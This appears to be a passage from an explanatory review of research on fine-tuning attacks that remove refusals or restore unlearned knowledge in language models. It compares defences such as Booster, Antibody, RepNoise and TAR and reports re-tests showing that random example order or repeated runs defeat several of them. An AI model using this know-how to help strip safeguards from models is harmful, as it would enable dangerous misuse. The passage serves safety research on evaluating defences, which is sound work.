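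Every run used the same total number of examples and so took the same number of gradient steps, about 1,260 at a batch size of 16. Extra training therefore can't explain the rise from left to right, though it could in the 2023 runs on Llama 2. The share of harmful data still rises with the number of harmful examples.

The ordinarily aligned model needed at most 50 harmful examples to reach a 10% threshold, while Booster needed between 201 and 250, at least four times as many. Lisa and Antibody stayed below the threshold throughout.

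The attack was mild, though. Even the ordinarily aligned model gave harmful replies to only 28% of requests after 250 harmful examples, whereas the 2023 study reached 50% on a Llama 2 model of the same size with ten. The mathematics problems, a lower learning rate and a different judge could all have contributed to the difference. The table shows that some defences work well when an undefended model keeps most of its refusals, but not how they would perform under the conditions of the 2023 study.

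Antibody did less well when the harmless examples were everyday instructions instead of mathematics. With about 140 harmful examples in a set of 700, the model trained with Antibody gave harmful replies to 24.2% of the requests, compared with 39.5% for a model with ordinary alignment. This result comes from a single run of 100 epochs, so the change in harmless data may not be the only reason it was worse than the result with mathematics.

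#### What happens to Booster with larger sets

Nguyen and colleagues also tested Booster on larger files, keeping the harmful share at 20%.

| Harmful examples | All examples | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 300 | 1,500 | 31.8% |
| 400 | 2,000 | 39.5% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 44.5% |

Booster delayed the loss of refusals but did not prevent it. Its rate of harmful replies rose most steeply between 200 and 300 harmful examples, so a test that stopped at 100 could have suggested that it was nearly immune. The number of training steps grew along with the files, which probably affected the results. With 250 harmful examples in a set of 1,000, Booster's rate was 13.5%. With 300 harmful examples and 50% more steps, it was more than twice as high. Antibody's own results for the larger files appear only in a chart.

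Booster resisted harmful fine-tuning much better when it was aligned on more data. With 200 harmful examples in the customer's file, its rate was 43.5% after alignment on 1,000 requests, 31.2% after 2,500 and 9.1% after about 5,000. Antibody's rate fell from 8.4% to 1.2% over the same range. Yang and colleagues saw no such effect with ordinary safety data, but their models ended so close to full compliance that an effect could not have shown up.

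#### How much of the protection belongs to the model

Antibody tested its parts by adding them one at a time and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful. The new alignment objective reduced the share of harmful replies from 23.9% to 13.0%. Then weighting the examples during fine-tuning lowered it to 4.4%, and adding another alignment objective, designed to keep those weights reliable, lowered it to 1.2%.

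Someone who downloads a model wouldn't use the weighting. The first reduction, which cuts the harm by a little less than half, is the only protection in this test that clearly belongs to the model itself. The further alignment objective doesn't reliably replace the weighting. When the team added it to Booster, harmful replies fell from 9.1% to 5.3% at 200 harmful examples but rose from 44.5% to 48.5% at 500. Constraining a model's opening tokens also depends on the vendor, because it changes the loss used in fine-tuning.

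Antibody suggests that a vendor can make refusals depend much less on the number of harmful examples in a fine-tuning file that mixes harmful and benign data. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the defense fails under sufficiently aggressive training and adds computation to every customer's job. The underlying aligned model is still fairly easy to change.

### Refusals in models with published weights

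RepNoise has to work without a vendor's help. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the hardened Llama 2 model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. Its average harmfulness score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13 in every case, compared with 0.47 to 0.74 for the ordinary chat model. It also scored nearly as well as the original on general tests and learned harmless tasks equally well. Taken at face value, these results mean that RepNoise raises the minimum number of harmful examples needed to remove Llama 2's refusals from tens to more than 10,000.

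One control complicates the explanation that RepNoise works by removing information. A network with random weights scored 0.46 to 0.49 after training on 1,000 harmful examples and 0.82 to 0.86 after 10,000. It is very unlikely to have written useful answers, so by 10,000 examples the classifier must largely have been reacting to imitation of the training text. The comparison also suggests that missing information isn't the whole reason for RepNoise's low scores. If it were, the hardened model should have learned to imitate harmful text at least as readily as the random network. RepNoise seems to have disrupted training on harmful text in some way, which a different training procedure might avoid.

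RepNoise protected against kinds of harm left out of the hardening. The researchers withheld five categories one at a time, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from the missing category, and got scores of 0.14 or less. But those examples came from the same collection as the ones used for hardening. RepNoise did not protect against fine-tuning on harmful questions from a different source, which is a serious limitation because a defender can't know which examples an attacker will use.

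#### The re-test

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the published RepNoise model. They could reproduce the original scores exactly, but only by presenting the training examples in the same fixed order. When they ran each attack five times with the examples in random order, the most harmful of the five runs at the two higher learning rates was almost as harmful as the undefended model. With another implementation of the same attack, the defence gave practically no protection.

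Averages are a poor measure of a defence whose results vary this much, because someone with the weights could fine-tune several times and keep the most compliant model. If each run had a hypothetical 30% chance of removing the refusals, the chance that at least one of five independent runs would succeed is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. The original claim that 10,000 examples weren't enough did not hold after small changes to one training procedure.

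Rosati and colleagues had already warned that more data and stronger settings could defeat RepNoise, and that it was not yet a comprehensive defence. They expected better tuning and larger defensive datasets to improve it. Qi and colleagues also accept that such methods could improve, and that they may still make attacks require more resources in some cases. They object mainly to broad claims of durability based on a narrow set of attacks.

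TAR's original results on refusals were modest. Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with jailbreak prompts after five fine-tuning attacks. On average, the prompts succeeded 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model and 63.9% against the TAR version, according to the paper's table, though the text gives 61.7% for TAR. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. In the same test, the prompts succeeded 74.5% of the time against a RepNoise version of Llama 2, which was independent evidence against RepNoise's durability. All these success rates may be lower for plainly worded requests.

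In a broader test, Hossain and colleagues made 21 models highly harmful, including some with added defences. They also describe a lack of reproducible, realistic testing in the field, where each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, tracks a model's safety throughout fine-tuning and summarises it in one number, the tamper resistance integral. Such measurements would show whether a hardened model resists fine-tuning or only loses its refusals later, as Booster did.

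### Removed knowledge

Some of the most impressive results for hardened models measure whether dangerous knowledge stays removed, rather than whether the model still refuses. The developer tries to remove what a model knows about a dangerous subject, and an attacker tries to restore it by training the model on text about that subject. The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that serves as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

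A model's WMDP score doesn't show whether it refuses harmful requests, since a model can score 25% and refuse nothing, or score 70% and refuse every harmful request in conversation. Attacks on refusals also use different training data from attacks on removed knowledge. The former use pairs of requests and replies, often only a few dozen, while the latter use long passages of text over hundreds or thousands of steps. If a safeguard withstands 500 steps of one kind of attack, that doesn't show that it would withstand 500 steps of the other.

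Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B in both settings. In the knowledge setting, they used up to 26 different attacks, each 500 steps long by default, and averaged the results.

| Subject | Original model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best other method after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
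| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

In biology, TAR had lowered accuracy by 42.4 percentage points, and the attacks restored only 7.1 points, about a sixth. On refusals, the same method left the model only 9 points better than a model with ordinary alignment. Accuracy in other subjects also fell substantially, by 10.6 points on average.

Qi and colleagues re-tested the biology version by running three of the original attacks five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third restored accuracy to about 45%. These published values again fell within the range of the new results, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the original model's accuracy.

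Even before the attacks, the first TAR model that Qi and colleagues examined retained some of the knowledge. Without any further training, it answered more than 45% of the questions correctly when they presented the questions in another format. Tamirisa and colleagues found that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities, and they released a corrected model. Changing the format did not raise the corrected model's accuracy, which resolved that objection, but the three repeated attacks were on the corrected model.

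The corrected model also lost other abilities in becoming safer in biology. It often gave garbled replies to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, and its accuracy on school mathematics was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama 3. It complied with 32.2% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 22.2%, while the first TAR model complied with 58.3%. Removing harmful knowledge had weakened refusals, so the two clearly need to be measured separately.

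Tamirisa and colleagues still think the problem is tractable. They acknowledge that TAR resists some types of attack better than others, and they report that they could fix particular weaknesses by adding the relevant attacks to the simulated ones. They have also narrowed their claim from resistance for up to 5,000 steps, as quoted by Qi and colleagues, to resistance for hundreds of steps in a later version of their paper.

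Che and colleagues (2025) compared safeguards under attacks on a model's weights and activations. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Che's group also found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and damaged other abilities. The most resistant method in Che's comparison was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues used it as a baseline for a model that had never learned the material.

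#### Knowledge that was never there

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. A less strict version kept flagged documents in the final stage if a classifier classified them as harmless.

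The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That is more than ten times what the team's comparison safeguards withstood, and the filtering did not visibly reduce unrelated abilities. The team reports that earlier methods for making a finished model resistant fail within several hundred steps at most.

O'Brien and colleagues measured how slowly models learn a subject that was filtered out of their training data. They did not train these models as chat assistants, so the experiment didn't test refusals. The attack on the filtered models used 12,000 times as much text as five passes through ten 500-token harmful examples, but this ratio doesn't show that filtering makes refusals more durable.

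Even 300 million tokens may be a small amount by that standard. If the documents removed from the main stage were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens, and the attack supplied less than 1% as many. The comparison is rough because the filter was deliberately broad, so many of the removed documents were probably harmless or irrelevant. Still, it suggests that the resistance lasted so long because the attacker had to teach the model the subject instead of reviving an ability it already had.

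The filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with dangerous information in the prompt.

Filtering the training text is also unsuited to many of the requests that chat models refuse. A developer can leave out specialised biology, but a model that can write a persuasive business email can also write a fraudulent one, and no filter could remove only the second ability. A developer who publishes the weights has to rely on refusals for such requests, and the methods for making refusals harder to remove have so far failed in re-tests or given only modest protection.
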